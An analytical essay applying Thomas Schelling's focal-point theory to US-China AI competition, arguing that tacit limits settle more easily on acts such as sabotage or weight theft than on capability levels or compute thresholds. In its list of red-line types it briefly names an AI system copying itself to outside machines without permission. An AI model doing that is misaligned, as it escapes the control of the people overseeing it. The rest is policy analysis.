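# Limits on acts and limits on capability levels in the rivalry over AI

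## How rivals settle on limits without an agreement

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable AI systems, and no treaty between them limits how they do it. Each government could take steps that the other would regard as dangerous. It could bomb or sabotage the other's data centers, steal a model from the other's companies, give an AI system a part in decisions to use nuclear weapons, or simply keep building more capable AI. Without a treaty, which of these steps would each government hold back from if it expected the other to do the same?

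A tacit limit is a restraint that rivals observe without a binding agreement, because each expects the other to observe it too. Such limits may form more easily around distinct acts, such as an attack or a theft, than around levels of AI capability. This claim draws on reasoning that the American economist Thomas Schelling developed during the Cold War. His examples were poison gas, rivers and atomic bombs, so extending his reasoning to AI is a contestable inference.

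A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Developers train it by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without repeating the training. Training compute is the amount of calculation that training takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). This calculation happens in data centers, which house many thousands of specialized chips.

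A government may fear a rival's progress in AI because it could bring better weapons, better cyberattacks and a faster-growing economy. It may also fear that a long enough lead would let the rival dictate terms to everyone else, or that the rival will lose control of what it builds. These fears tempt a state to strike early, but they also give both sides a reason to want some limits to hold.

### Coordination without communication

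In his article *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (1957), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980), Schelling examined how enemies could settle on limits when they could not or would not negotiate, or would not trust any agreement they reached. He began with an easier case, in which people want the same thing but cannot talk.

A man loses his wife in a department store, and they have not arranged where to meet. She will go where she thinks he will go, which depends on where he thinks she will go, and so on without end. They can still meet if there is a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too.

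Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on a sample he admitted was unscientific. He asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if their partner named the same; 36 said heads and 6 said tails. When asked to tick one of sixteen squares in a grid, 24 of 41 people ticked the upper left corner. When asked to divide $100 into two piles the same way as an unseen partner, 36 of 41 split it evenly. In the best-known question, two people have to meet in New York City on a given day without having arranged a place or time. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Schelling noted that his respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut, which may explain why so many chose the station.

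An option of this sort is called a focal point. People who cannot negotiate both pick it because each expects the other to find it obvious. The quality that makes it stand out is usually called salience. A focal point need not be the best option or a fair one, and which option stands out depends on who the people are and what they know about each other. It must, however, be unique or nearly so. On one of Schelling's maps, which had a single house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

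Rival states do not want the same thing, so the department store example only partly applies to them. Schelling therefore changed the prizes in the heads-or-tails game. The two players still win only if they match, but heads pays player A $3 and player B $2, while tails pays the reverse. Sixteen of 22 A's chose heads, as did 15 of 22 B's, even though B's prize for heads was smaller. Schelling thought this was substantially better than chance, which slightly overstates the result. His counts imply that about 58 percent of random pairs would match, compared with 50 percent if players tossed coins and about 75 percent in the version without a conflict of interest.

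Other games produced a much stronger effect. In one, three players had to write the letters A, B and C in the same order. The player whose letter came first would get $3, and the player whose letter came last would get $1. Fourteen of the 16 people assigned the letter C wrote the alphabetical order, ABC, which put them last, because they could not expect the other two players to choose any other order.

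The game closest to war has two commanders who must each send troops to occupy a line on a map. Each wants as much ground as possible, but neither wants a fight. The troops clash if the lines overlap or leave a wide gap between them. The map has roads, buildings and one river. Of the 22 people who commanded one army, 14 drew their line exactly along the river, and so did 14 of those who commanded the other. The 15 people who didn't choose the river drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings among them would have avoided a clash.

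A focal point can also disappear. Schelling asked people to share a $25 tax with a partner without talking, where one had an income of $100 and the other $150. Most chose $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added details of family size and spending habits to the question, most went back to an even split. The incomes were still given, but so many other things might now matter that nobody could be sure which the other person would use.

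### What a focal point cannot do

These games all reward players for making the same choice. In a real rivalry, a state may gain most by breaking a limit that the other side keeps, however obvious the limit is. The economist Roger Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) uses two standard games to distinguish these situations. Each player chooses to be friendly or aggressive, and the numbers give the first player's payoff, then the second's.

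| Choices | Stag hunt | Prisoners' dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both friendly | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |
| First aggressive, second friendly | 4, 0 | 5, 0 |
| First friendly, second aggressive | 0, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Both aggressive | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by departing alone. The stag hunt has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, one where both are friendly and one where both are aggressive. If the second player is friendly, the first gets 5 by being friendly and only 4 by attacking, so mutual restraint can sustain itself once both expect it. A focal point, which is anything that draws both players' attention to one equilibrium, gives each a reason to play it. The prisoners' dilemma has only one equilibrium, mutual aggression. A player who expects friendliness gets 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back, so a focal point cannot sustain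 mutual restraint.

Rivals can show restraint in a prisoners' dilemma if their relationship continues. In Myerson's example, the same two players play a prisoners' dilemma and then a stag hunt, each following the rule "be friendly until someone is aggressive, but thereafter be aggressive." A player who attacks in the first game gains 2 (5 instead of 3) but loses 3 in the second (2 instead of 5), and so ends up worse off overall.

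That calculation depends on two conditions, and both matter for AI. The injured player has to find out about the attack, or it won't punish the attacker. There also has to be another round worth playing. A government would have little reason to worry about the next round if it believed that one successful theft, or one more year of training, would settle the whole contest in its favor.

### Gas, the Yalu and differences in kind

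Schelling's main conclusion about tacit agreements was that their terms have to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree, because each side infers from a concession whether the other will concede more. Someone who has demanded 60 percent can come down to 50 and hold there, because 50 is a recognizable place to stop. If he comes down to 49, the other party will assume he is still sliding. Any point on a smooth scale has neighbors that are nearly as good, so a bargainer who stops at one has no answer when asked why he did not go a little further. He can at least reply "If not here, where?" when he stops at a focal point.

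Britain, Germany and the United States did not use poison gas against one another on the battlefield in the Second World War, although Japan did use it against Chinese troops. A rule permitting some gas would have had to specify how much, where, against whom and with what warning, and enemies could hardly settle those questions by watching each other. Schelling listed several such compromises, such as allowing gas only for defending forces, and granted that some might have made sense. "No gas" needed no such detail, so it was almost the only candidate when each side could only guess what rule the other had in mind.

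Schelling returned to the case in *Arms and Influence* (1966), in a chapter on what he called the idiom of military action. The blog Isegoria reprinted long passages of the chapter in *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). Schelling argued that the prospect of gas in return enforced the limit. One objection is that the limit was not tacit, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already outlawed chemical weapons in war. He replied that the protocol merely gave both sides a rule they could keep if they chose to.

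A commenter on the reprint, writing as T. Beholder, argues that gas shells were useful only in narrow circumstances, and that an artillery commander with limited transport would nearly always have preferred another crate of high explosive. The commenter gives no figures, but the point is fair. If gas was not worth much, armies gave up little by abstaining from it, and the case is weaker evidence for the power of a clear line than Schelling suggests.

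The Korean War of 1950–53 is a stronger example, because both sides held back from attacks they had reason to make. American aircraft did not bomb across the Yalu, the river that marks most of the border between North Korea and China, and the United States did not use nuclear weapons. The other side did not bomb South Korea, including the vital port of Pusan, or attack American bases in Japan. Within those limits, the fighting was as intense as in the world wars.

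Schelling called the Yalu doubly distinctive because it was both a river and a national boundary. If American commanders had instead chosen a line through open country nine miles south of it, Chinese observers would have seen bombs falling in some places and not in others, and could not have inferred a rule. Because the limit was the river, they could infer one, and could also have recognized a single raid on the far bank as a change of policy.

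Schelling thought the only limit on atomic bombs obvious enough to go without saying was "no size, on any target." Of any other limit, he asked why ten bombs and not eleven, or why enemy airfields and not bridges. He also conceded that the line did not follow physical effects, which matters a good deal for any extension to AI. A one-kiloton nuclear bomb has about the same explosive force as a thousand tons of TNT dropped in a single attack, but people treat them as different because everybody expects everybody else to. A difference in kind therefore depends partly on facts about the world and partly on a habit of perception that people have not yet formed about new technologies.

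Restraint can become more habitual each time rivals practice it. Schelling believed that the nonuse of nuclear weapons in Korea set the precedent for later restraint. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), he recalled that the novelist C. P. Snow had in 1960 called nuclear war within a decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the powers drastically reduced their armaments. By the time of the lecture, no state had used a nuclear weapon in war for sixty years. Schelling called this a stunning achievement but allowed that it may have been stunning good fortune, and the record cannot show which it was.

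The Korean War also shows that a side can break even a clear limit when keeping it would mean losing something vital. At the start of the war no Chinese troops were fighting, which was a clear limit, but they later entered in force. Schelling attributed this mainly to China's need to stop the Americans from conquering all of Korea.

Schelling claimed less for his theory than later readers sometimes have. He wrote that it gave no strong new sense of how probable tacit agreement was, only a better idea of where to look for its terms. Critics have questioned its assumptions. Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* describes a bargain in his sense as a rational decision to stop bad things from happening or let good things begin. Leaders who are angry or misread what they see may not bargain in that sense. *Contra Schelling* places the theory in its setting,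 a contest between two nuclear-armed superpowers over places like Berlin. The AI rivalry resembles that contest in some ways, but private companies build much of the technology, and a government can keep to a limit only on things it controls.

### Acts, levels and red lines

Schelling thought his conclusion held for "restrained competition in every field in which it occurs," which is the basis for applying it to AI. Applying it requires a distinction that he drew mostly by example.

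A limit on an act restrains what a state does, such as striking a rival's data center or letting an AI system order a nuclear launch. A limit on a level restrains how much of something a state has or how capable its AI is. For example, a state might train no model with more than a stated number of FLOP, or build no system that scores above a stated mark on some test. "No gas" and "no bombing across the Yalu" were limits on acts. American help to the French in Indochina, another of Schelling's examples, shows the difference. The United States sent equipment but no troops, and others could see where its help stopped. Had it sent some troops, it would have had trouble persuading anyone that more would not follow.

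The distinction between acts and levels does not perfectly match the distinction between differences in kind and differences in degree. Acts also come in degrees. There are many intermediate steps between reading a data center's email and destroying the building, and a rule against "serious" interference would raise the same questions as a rule permitting some gas. Levels, meanwhile, sometimes have natural stopping places, such as zero or a round number. Schelling pointed out that the countries funding the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration, an aid agency of the 1940s, argued over many formulas for their contributions and ended with a flat 1 percent of gross national product. The thirty-eighth parallel, a focus for the stalemate in Korea, is also a number on a scale, one that is printed on everyone's map. Schelling's theory therefore allows for limits on levels, but it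 predicts that they will need help, such as a number both sides already recognize and a quantity both sides measure in the same way.

Discussion of AI tends to blur all this by calling every sort of limit a "red line." The phrase covers at least three different things:

- what a state does, such as sabotaging a rival's computers
- what an AI system does, such as copying itself to outside machines without permission
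- how capable a system is, such as being able to carry out AI research without human help

Schelling's theory applies directly only to the conduct of states, because a tacit limit needs parties who can choose to keep it and who form expectations about each other. A government can decide not to connect an AI system to its nuclear forces, and it can decide how to test and confine the system, but it cannot decide that the system will never misbehave. It has even less direct control over capability, since developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. To respect a capability threshold, a government would have to turn it into something it can choose, such as stopping a training run at a certain point, and its rival would have to recognize that choice from the outside.

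### Tacit limits, spoken understandings and treaties

A limit can be tacit, resting only on silent expectation, or it can rest on a spoken understanding or a verified treaty. In a spoken understanding, leaders state the limit aloud, separately or together, without accepting any legal duty or inspection. A verified treaty includes definitions, counting rules and some means of checking compliance. The difference matters most for limits on capability levels. Treaty negotiators can define a quantity, agree on how to measure it and send people to inspect, while rivals who rely on a tacit limit have only what each can see and already recognizes.

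The boundaries between these forms are loose, and Schelling thought that even one-sided talk could help. In another of his games, two players with different prizes had to choose the same letter out of five, and neither knew what the other stood to win. One player proposed R, his own best letter, just before the organizer cut off communication. Eight of the nine people who received this proposal chose R. They had not agreed to it and had no reason to think it suited them, but it was the only letter proposed. By the same logic, a government may be able to establish a limit that favors itself by naming it publicly, even without a reply.

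Governments may also have a reason not to discuss limits. Schelling observed that American willingness to answer a local Soviet attack with atomic weapons depended on Washington's confidence that the exchange would stay limited. Moscow could therefore weaken American resolve by refusing to discuss limits. A state that worries about strikes on its data centers could likewise prefer that its rival not know how far it would retaliate.

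## The argument that acts make better limits than capability levels

Schelling's reasoning about gas and rivers supports a claim about AI only with several further assumptions. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A limit that nobody negotiates has to look obvious to both sides.
2. Acts differ from one another in kind, while AI capability grows by degrees.
3. Each side can tell more easily whether an act has happened than whether a rival has passed a level.
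4. A rival can pass a level in steps that are each too small to answer.
5. A ban on an act costs both sides more nearly the same than a cap on capability, which binds the leader and the follower differently.

If these five premises are right, rivals should settle on tacit limits more easily for acts than for capability levels. Premise 1 is Schelling's view. Writers on AI have published versions of premises 2, 3 and 4, mostly to criticize particular capability thresholds. Premise 5 is an inference, and so is the step from the premises to the conclusion.

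Much of the published reasoning comes from *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent the development of smarter-than-human AI. The essay replies to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. MIRI lists seven conditions for deterrence to work, and three of them concern the line that triggers a response. The rival must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing the line, the other side must be able to monitor it, and both must understand where it is. MIRI thinks a line drawn at advanced AI capabilities meets none of these three conditions. It would rather draw the line earlier, at advanced chip manufacturing or at the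 concentration of computing power in data centers. It does not conclude that states should limit acts instead, and a ceiling on computing power is still a limit on a level.

### Premise 1: an unspoken limit has to look obvious

*Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reviews later experiments and reports that researchers have widely replicated the results of Schelling's informal games in which both players want the same thing.

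Later work also shows that a second obvious option can easily weaken the first. In one experiment from the review, two players held four cards each and could earn £10 by pooling their aces. Each wrote down a demand, and both got nothing if their demands totalled more than £10. When each player held two aces, 95 percent asked for £5. When one held three aces and the other held one, only about half the players in either position asked for £5, because a split of £7.50 and £2.50 now also made sense. Some of those with three aces asked for £6, a round number between £5 and £7.50.

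A capability limit would face a worse version of this problem. One government might measure capability in FLOP, another by test scores or by the share of AI research that runs without people, and each scale has many possible stopping points. Different countries may also notice different options. In a study with American and Indian players, the Indians were more likely to follow a prompt toward an unequal outcome, while the Americans responded more to a prompt toward an equal one. The study had no Chinese participants, but it is a reason not to assume Washington and Beijing would find the same threshold obvious.

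Governments can talk, however, and later evidence supports Schelling's view that even one-sided talk helps. In another of the reviewed experiments, two players had to choose the same option but preferred different ones. They reached the first player's favorite 19 percent of the time when neither could communicate, and 96 percent when the first player could send one non-binding message. But the players had only two options and could not misunderstand the message. A proposal that both sides stop before their models become "too capable" would be less clear.

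Some advocates of capability thresholds seem to accept that the thresholds need to be spelled out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a regime of threatened sabotage could arise without explicit coordination, but it favors formal or informal agreements that define which capabilities are of concern. This is roughly what Schelling's theory would predict.

Premise 1 is compatible with some obvious limits failing, and the prisoners' dilemma shows why some will. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) compare past successes and failures in arms control and argue that the outcome depends partly on a weapon's military value weighed against how horrible people think it is, and partly on political and social conditions that make control feasible.

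### Premise 2: acts differ in kind, capability in degree

Domestic rules on AI mostly restrict uses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 90 prohibitions on a use of AI, 24 on a capability and 13 on an outcome. The United Arab Emirates, Australia and India account for most of the capability bans. The study contrasts this focus on uses with the international debate on red lines, which mostly concerns capabilities. The count is weak evidence about rivals, because courts and regulators can interpret a domestic ban. But it suggests that officials find uses easier to specify than capabilities, or more worth specifying.

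MIRI gives the main reason to think that capability grows by degrees: each new model speeds up the work of AI researchers a little more than the last. It therefore expects no sudden break between ordinary software development and AI that improves itself. Progress is also general, so a developer that tries to build a better programming model will probably get one that is better at AI research too, whether or not it wanted that. A limit on dangerous research ability would therefore have to cover much ordinary commercial work.

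Hendrycks has proposed a capability line that looks more like a difference in kind. His example is thousands of AI systems carrying out AI research with no human involvement. This sets the line at zero, much as "no gas" did, and he expects the process to take months and to be visible enough for a rival to disrupt. His line is probably the best candidate for a salient capability threshold. MIRI answers that the process might move too fast for anyone to respond, and that a line so close to the danger leaves almost no margin for error. Schelling's test is also difficult to apply, because although the threshold is clearly defined, a foreign intelligence service would struggle to tell a laboratory where people still do 5% of the research from one where they do none.

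The boundaries between acts can also be unclear. *Legal Deterrence by Denial* (2025) describes gray-zone aggression, hostile conduct that damages another state but stays short of the fairly clear legal lines on armed force. Many countries are more likely to face this than an invasion. A rival trying to slow an AI project could also stay short of those lines, so premise 2 has to be tested separately for each act. The breaks in this table are inferences from Schelling's theory.

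| Act | Steps that lead up to it | Where a difference in kind might lie |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a data center | Mapping its networks, slowing its computers, damaging its cooling equipment, bombing it | Physical destruction |
| Theft of model weights | Hiring the developer's engineers, training a model on another model's outputs (distillation), copying the weights | Taking the weights themselves |
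| AI in nuclear command | Sorting sensor data, warning of an attack, recommending a response, ordering a launch | The decision to launch |

In each case, the clear limit covers less than the name of the act suggests. A limit that barred only physical destruction would leave a rival free to corrupt a training run remotely. A limit that barred AI only from deciding to launch would still let it produce the warning on which a president acts. Rivals might still agree to these narrow limits, even though much of what the two governments fear would remain outside them.

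### Premise 3: an act is easier to observe than a level

An invented example shows why a level is hard to police. Suppose that two governments observe a limit at T = 100 on some scale of AI capability, and that neither lets the other inspect its laboratories. A rival's true level is x. Intelligence analysts estimate it with an error that follows a normal distribution, centered on zero with a standard deviation of 10, and they report a violation whenever their estimate exceeds 100. If the rival is in fact below the limit, the chance of a false alarm is

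1 − Φ((T − x)/10),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

A rival that keeps to the limit with a true level of 95 sets off a false alarm 31 percent of the time. That rate falls to 2.5 percent only at a true level of about 80, so a government that wanted to be reasonably safe from a false accusation would have to stay about a fifth below the limit it had accepted. The test also misses violations. A rival at 110, well over the limit, goes undetected 16 percent of the time.

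The analysts could reduce false alarms by reporting a violation only when their estimate is above 115. A rival at 95 would then cause a false alarm about 2 percent of the time, but the analysts would miss a rival at 110 in 69 percent of cases. With an error of this size, no trigger level makes both false alarms and missed violations rare.

Whether repeated estimates help depends on how the analysts use them. If they make four independent estimates of a rival at 90 and raise the alarm whenever any of them exceeds 100, they accuse it falsely about half the time. If they average the four, the standard deviation falls from 10 to 5, and the chance of missing a rival at 110 drops to about 2 percent. But averaging reduces only independent errors. If every estimate rests on the same misleading test or unreliable source, averaging even a hundred of them does little to improve accuracy.

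These numbers depend on the assumed error. With a standard deviation of 2, a rival at 95 would trigger a false alarm less than 1 percent of the time, and a numerical limit would work quite well. Poor measurement defeats a tacit limit on a level, while a smooth scale is much less of a problem if both sides can read it accurately. This is part of the case for limits on chips or large data centers, which a foreign government can at least try to count. Researchers dispute how well anyone can measure AI capability itself. Developers themselves struggle to predict what a model will be able to do, and a foreign government has to judge from a distance. MIRI points out that a model can also improve considerably after its main training ends.

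*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would have to threaten an attack over a limit it cannot yet monitor to get the inspections it needs to monitor that limit.

A destroyed data center, by contrast, leaves visible damage, which analysts can confirm without estimating whether a capability score is above 100. Some acts are harder to detect. A thief can copy a file and leave the original in place. Knowing that an attack took place also does not establish who ordered it. Premise 3 is therefore plausible for open attacks but doubtful for secret ones.

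Governments could also settle on an AI limit because they can observe it, and find that it has little bearing on the danger. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that American debates in the Cold War dwelt on the nuclear balance and on loopholes in treaties, and paid too little attention to the Soviet goals that gave those things their meaning. He sees a similar preference for tangible indicators in the early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb, which in his view concentrated too much on setting a red line. This risk is a good reason to doubt the value of some limits on acts, but it does not count against the claim that such limits form more easily.

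### Premise 4: a rival can pass a level in small steps

Suppose a government would lose 10 by answering a violation, counting both money and the risk of war, and loses 3 each time its rival takes a step beyond a limit. No single step is worth answering by itself, but after ten steps the government has lost 30. A government that foresaw all ten would do better to answer the first, but it would have to convince its rival and its own public that a loss of 3 was the start of a loss of 30. An obvious line helps because both sides can treat the first crossing as a sign of what will follow.

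Dan Altman, a political scientist, studies how states exploit lines that are less clear. His article "Advancing without Attacking" (2018) describes crises more as a game of maneuver, in which a state takes what it can without crossing the line that would bring a forceful reply. The usual account instead has each side trying to convince the other that it is willing to fight. South Asian Voices' review of the article, *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics*, explains the main methods. A state can seize something outright, a move diplomats call a fait accompli, and leave its opponent to decide whether to fight over it. It can also impose a new situation that is hard for the opponent to live with. To do either safely, it goes around the opponent's red line or acts in a gray area where nobody can be sure that the line applies.

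Both sides did this in the Berlin crisis of 1948–49. The Soviet Union closed the land routes into the western part of the city, and the Western powers flew supplies in. Each side changed the situation in its own favor and left the other to decide whether to fire the first shot.

In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) collected data on every land grab between states since 1918. States gained territory by fait accompli far more often than by threatening a rival until it gave up land. Two-thirds of the land grabs targeted a gray area, either a stretch of unclear border or an island between two countries. Altman concludes that gray areas make it easier to take something without provoking a war.

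Extending the argument from territory to AI is an inference, but MIRI makes much the same point when it warns of "salami slicing," in which a state advances in steps so small that none clearly crosses the line. Measurement error would make this easier. In the example above, if a government waits for an estimate of 115 before it complains, a rival that knows this can in effect advance 15 points beyond the limit without drawing a complaint.

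However, repeated slicing is less common than the argument might suggest. Altman's data on territory since 1918 contain only a few cases in which one state repeatedly took land from another in peacetime, including Germany's expansion in the 1930s and the disputes over the Spratly Islands. Land may be a poor guide to AI, though, because a state has to do something new and visible each time it seizes territory, while a company that trains a somewhat better model every few months is just continuing its normal business.

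States sometimes answer even a small step with force. In 1999 Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied positions on the Indian side without openly using force. India attacked when it discovered them, and Pakistan had to give up the ground, although American diplomacy also played a part. South Asian Voices concludes that Altman's framework explains little about two countries so ready to fight each other, and gives more weight to the threat of nuclear escalation. When India raided militant camps across the Line of Control in 2016, it broke Pakistan's limit on the use of force but kept the operation well below the scale at which Pakistan had threatened to use tactical nuclear weapons. Both were limits on acts, and India respected the one that carried the nuclear threat. Concern about a rival's response can therefore protect a limit as effectively as the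 limit's clarity.

Premise 4 also applies to acts, though less strongly. Pakistan has used armed groups outside its regular army against India, which obscures who is attacking. A state could do the same with hackers, or take the steps in the table above one at a time. A limit on an act resists slicing only where the next step is plainly a different kind of act.

### Premise 5: a ban on an act costs both sides more nearly the same

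Rivals may agree that some limit is better than none and still want different ones, because each limit would hurt some of them more than others. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested how much such differences matter in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008). They asked people to imagine a game with a student at the University of Chicago. Each player would choose the Sears Tower, then the city's most famous skyscraper, or the less well-known AT&T Building, and both would win money if they chose the same one. When the prize was $100 each at either building, 90 percent of 60 people chose the Sears Tower, which implies that 82 percent of random pairs would match. When one player would get an extra dollar at one building and the other player an extra dollar at the other, only 60 percent of 99 people chose the Sears Tower, which implies a match rate of about 52 percent, barely better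 than chance.

The same researchers ran games with two options labeled X and Y. X was the more salient label, probably because it comes first. In the games with unequal prizes, X paid more to one player and Y paid more to the other.

| Prizes when the two players match | Players who chose X | Expected share of pairs that match |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
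| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

A difference of ten cents pushed coordination below the 50 percent that coin tosses would have produced. In that version, the players who stood to gain more from X chose it less often than the others did, so many pairs made different choices. With larger differences, most players on each side chose the option that paid them more. Other researchers broadly replicated these results and found that tripling the stakes did not improve coordination.

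van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, found out what players were thinking. They had 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg play similar games in teams of two and write to their partners to explain each choice. When the prizes were equal, the students tended to reason from the labels and often asked what both teams should do. When the prizes differed, the large majority of messages were about the money. One student wrote that a team could afford to give in over four cents, expected the opposing team to think so too, and therefore proposed the option that paid the student's own team more. If the opposing team reasons in the same way, each side holds out for its own favorite and both get nothing.

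These results support the idea that unequal burdens disrupt focal points, which counts against capability caps on AI. But a ban on an act would not burden two governments exactly equally either. In the table, the smallest inequality produced the worst result, and if a difference of ten cents can ruin coordination over five dollars, a limit that is only more nearly equal might do no better than one that is grossly unequal.

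*Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) reports a more encouraging experiment. Two players saw a board with a base for each of them and several valuable discs. They claimed discs separately, and both got nothing if they claimed the same one. In some games one disc lay closer to each base, which suggested an obvious division. When the discs were of equal value, this cue raised the share of the available money that players could expect to earn from 47 to 84 percent. The share rose from 49 to 65 percent with discs worth 6 and 5, and from 46 to 51 percent with discs worth 8 and 3. With discs worth 10 and 1, the cue made no significant difference.

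Here a mild inequality did less damage than a severe one, as premise 5 requires. The board is also closer to a contest between states than a choice between two letters is, because the players divide things they want and the cue links each player to a particular share. Still, the subjects played for small sums and had no history with one another. The results show that unequal costs can weaken a focal point, but not how unequal the costs can be before two governments fail to settle on a limit.

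Keeping each side from knowing how much a limit would cost the other may not help them settle on one. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) found that players who knew only their own payoffs could not ignore them, even though the information was useless for coordination, and that focal-point cues had little effect. A government that knows exactly what a cap would cost its own companies, but can only guess at the cost to its rival, is in a similar position.

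Any cap on AI capability would affect the leading country and the trailing one differently. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models remain about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and warns that this gap may affect each state's incentives to join an agreement. If both governments capped AI at the level of today's best American model, American developers would have to stop at once, while Chinese developers could continue for about seven months and catch up. A higher cap would only postpone this, since American developers would reach it first and have to wait there. If each country instead froze its AI at its current level, the American lead would become permanent, and China would have little reason to accept.

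A ban on bombing data centers takes the same option away from both governments, whoever is ahead, but that option may be worth more to one than to the other. The country with more data centers has more to protect, and the country that is behind has more to gain from slowing its rival. The imbalance is clearer with a ban on stealing weights, which would take away one of the follower's ways of catching up but very little from the leader. Keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons seems to affect both sides more equally, provided that neither government thinks its forces are too vulnerable to wait for a human decision. Premise 5 therefore gives good reason to doubt capability caps, but it supports some limits on acts better than others.

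A ban on an act can also become more unequal over time. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider whether the United States could reassure its adversaries by promising not to threaten their survival, even if it gained AI that would let it do so easily. Such a promise would limit conduct but not capability. They point out that a country that would suffer for breaking its promise today may suffer little for breaking it once AI has made the country far more powerful, and that the officials who made the promise may change their minds or be replaced by others with different aims. Patell and Guest think it would be difficult to make the promise believable to an adversary that was certain the United States would gain such power. It would be easier if the adversary doubted that so large an advantage was possible, or expected it to be temporary, because the promise would then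 have to hold only until the balance changed again.

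## AI capability levels as limits: compute, tests and measured progress

Companies and governments have already defined many capability levels for AI. Most of these levels trigger a duty, such as publishing a safety plan, and few require anyone to stop. They also show how hard it would be for two rivals to recognize and measure the same level, whether it is stated as training compute, a dangerous ability or a test score.

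### Compute thresholds

Training compute is the easiest level to state, because it is a single number that developers can estimate before training begins. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its risks, although the developer can contest the presumption. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and counts compute used for later modifications as well as the original training. Developers above that threshold must publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents.

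Neither law forbids training a model above its compute threshold. Both use compute as a rough guide to what a model may be able to do, and the guide becomes less accurate each year as developers learn to reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g every year, a capability that once took C FLOP takes C/g^t after t years.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. The estimate ranged from 5 to 14 months, or from about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The table starts from a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The sixfold and sixteenfold rates are assumptions, included to show what happens if progress is faster than the paper estimated. The third column assumes chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations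 per second.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after two years | Chips needed for a 90-day run | Time for the compute needed to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 FLOP | About 32,000 | Never |
| 3x | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | About 3,600 | 2.1 years |
| 6x | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | About 890 | 1.3 years |
| 16x | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | About 125 | 10 months |

At the threefold rate, a model trained two years from now to match one that just reaches California's threshold today would barely reach the European threshold. At either of the faster rates, it would fall below both. Training would also leave less physical evidence. A foreign intelligence service might notice 32,000 chips working together for three months, but 125 chips would fit in a small server room. This weakens the case for compute as a limit that outsiders can measure.

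A fixed compute threshold still has some value. The leading developers usually put more compute into each new model, so the threshold continues to cover the most capable ones. Governments can also lower it. The European Commission can amend its threshold as efficiency improves, and California's law provides for a yearly review from 2027.

Without an agreement, two rivals would have to lower their limit in step, so they would need the same estimate of g. A threefold yearly gain roughly matches the rule "divide by ten every two years," which might be simple enough to be salient. But if the true gain were sixfold, after four years the rule would put the limit at 10^24 FLOP, about 13 times the compute then needed for the capability it was supposed to prevent. A government that suspected the gain was this fast would have good reason to demand a lower limit, but its rival could reasonably suspect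 its motives.

### Dangerous-capability thresholds

The alternative is to base the limit on the dangerous ability itself. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, described the usual form of a commitment to such a limit. If a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay releasing or even developing the model until they are. He called X a tripwire. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had announced that they intended to adopt one.

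Karnofsky wanted tripwires only for threats that were plausible, might arrive fairly soon and would be hard to guard against. He also looked for threats that could do enormous damage, meaning either a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. His six candidate tripwires included the ability to guide a nonexpert through making and releasing a catastrophic biological or chemical weapon, and the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

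The companies' own descriptions were much looser. Google's framework referred to a model "significantly enabling" a non-expert to develop known biological threats, OpenAI's to "meaningfully improved assistance," and Anthropic's to a model that would "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe. Karnofsky thought this did little harm while models were weak, since a model that cannot answer basic questions about biological weapons is below the threshold on any reasonable reading. Once models pass the easy tests, though, whether they have reached the threshold depends on what words like "significantly" mean.

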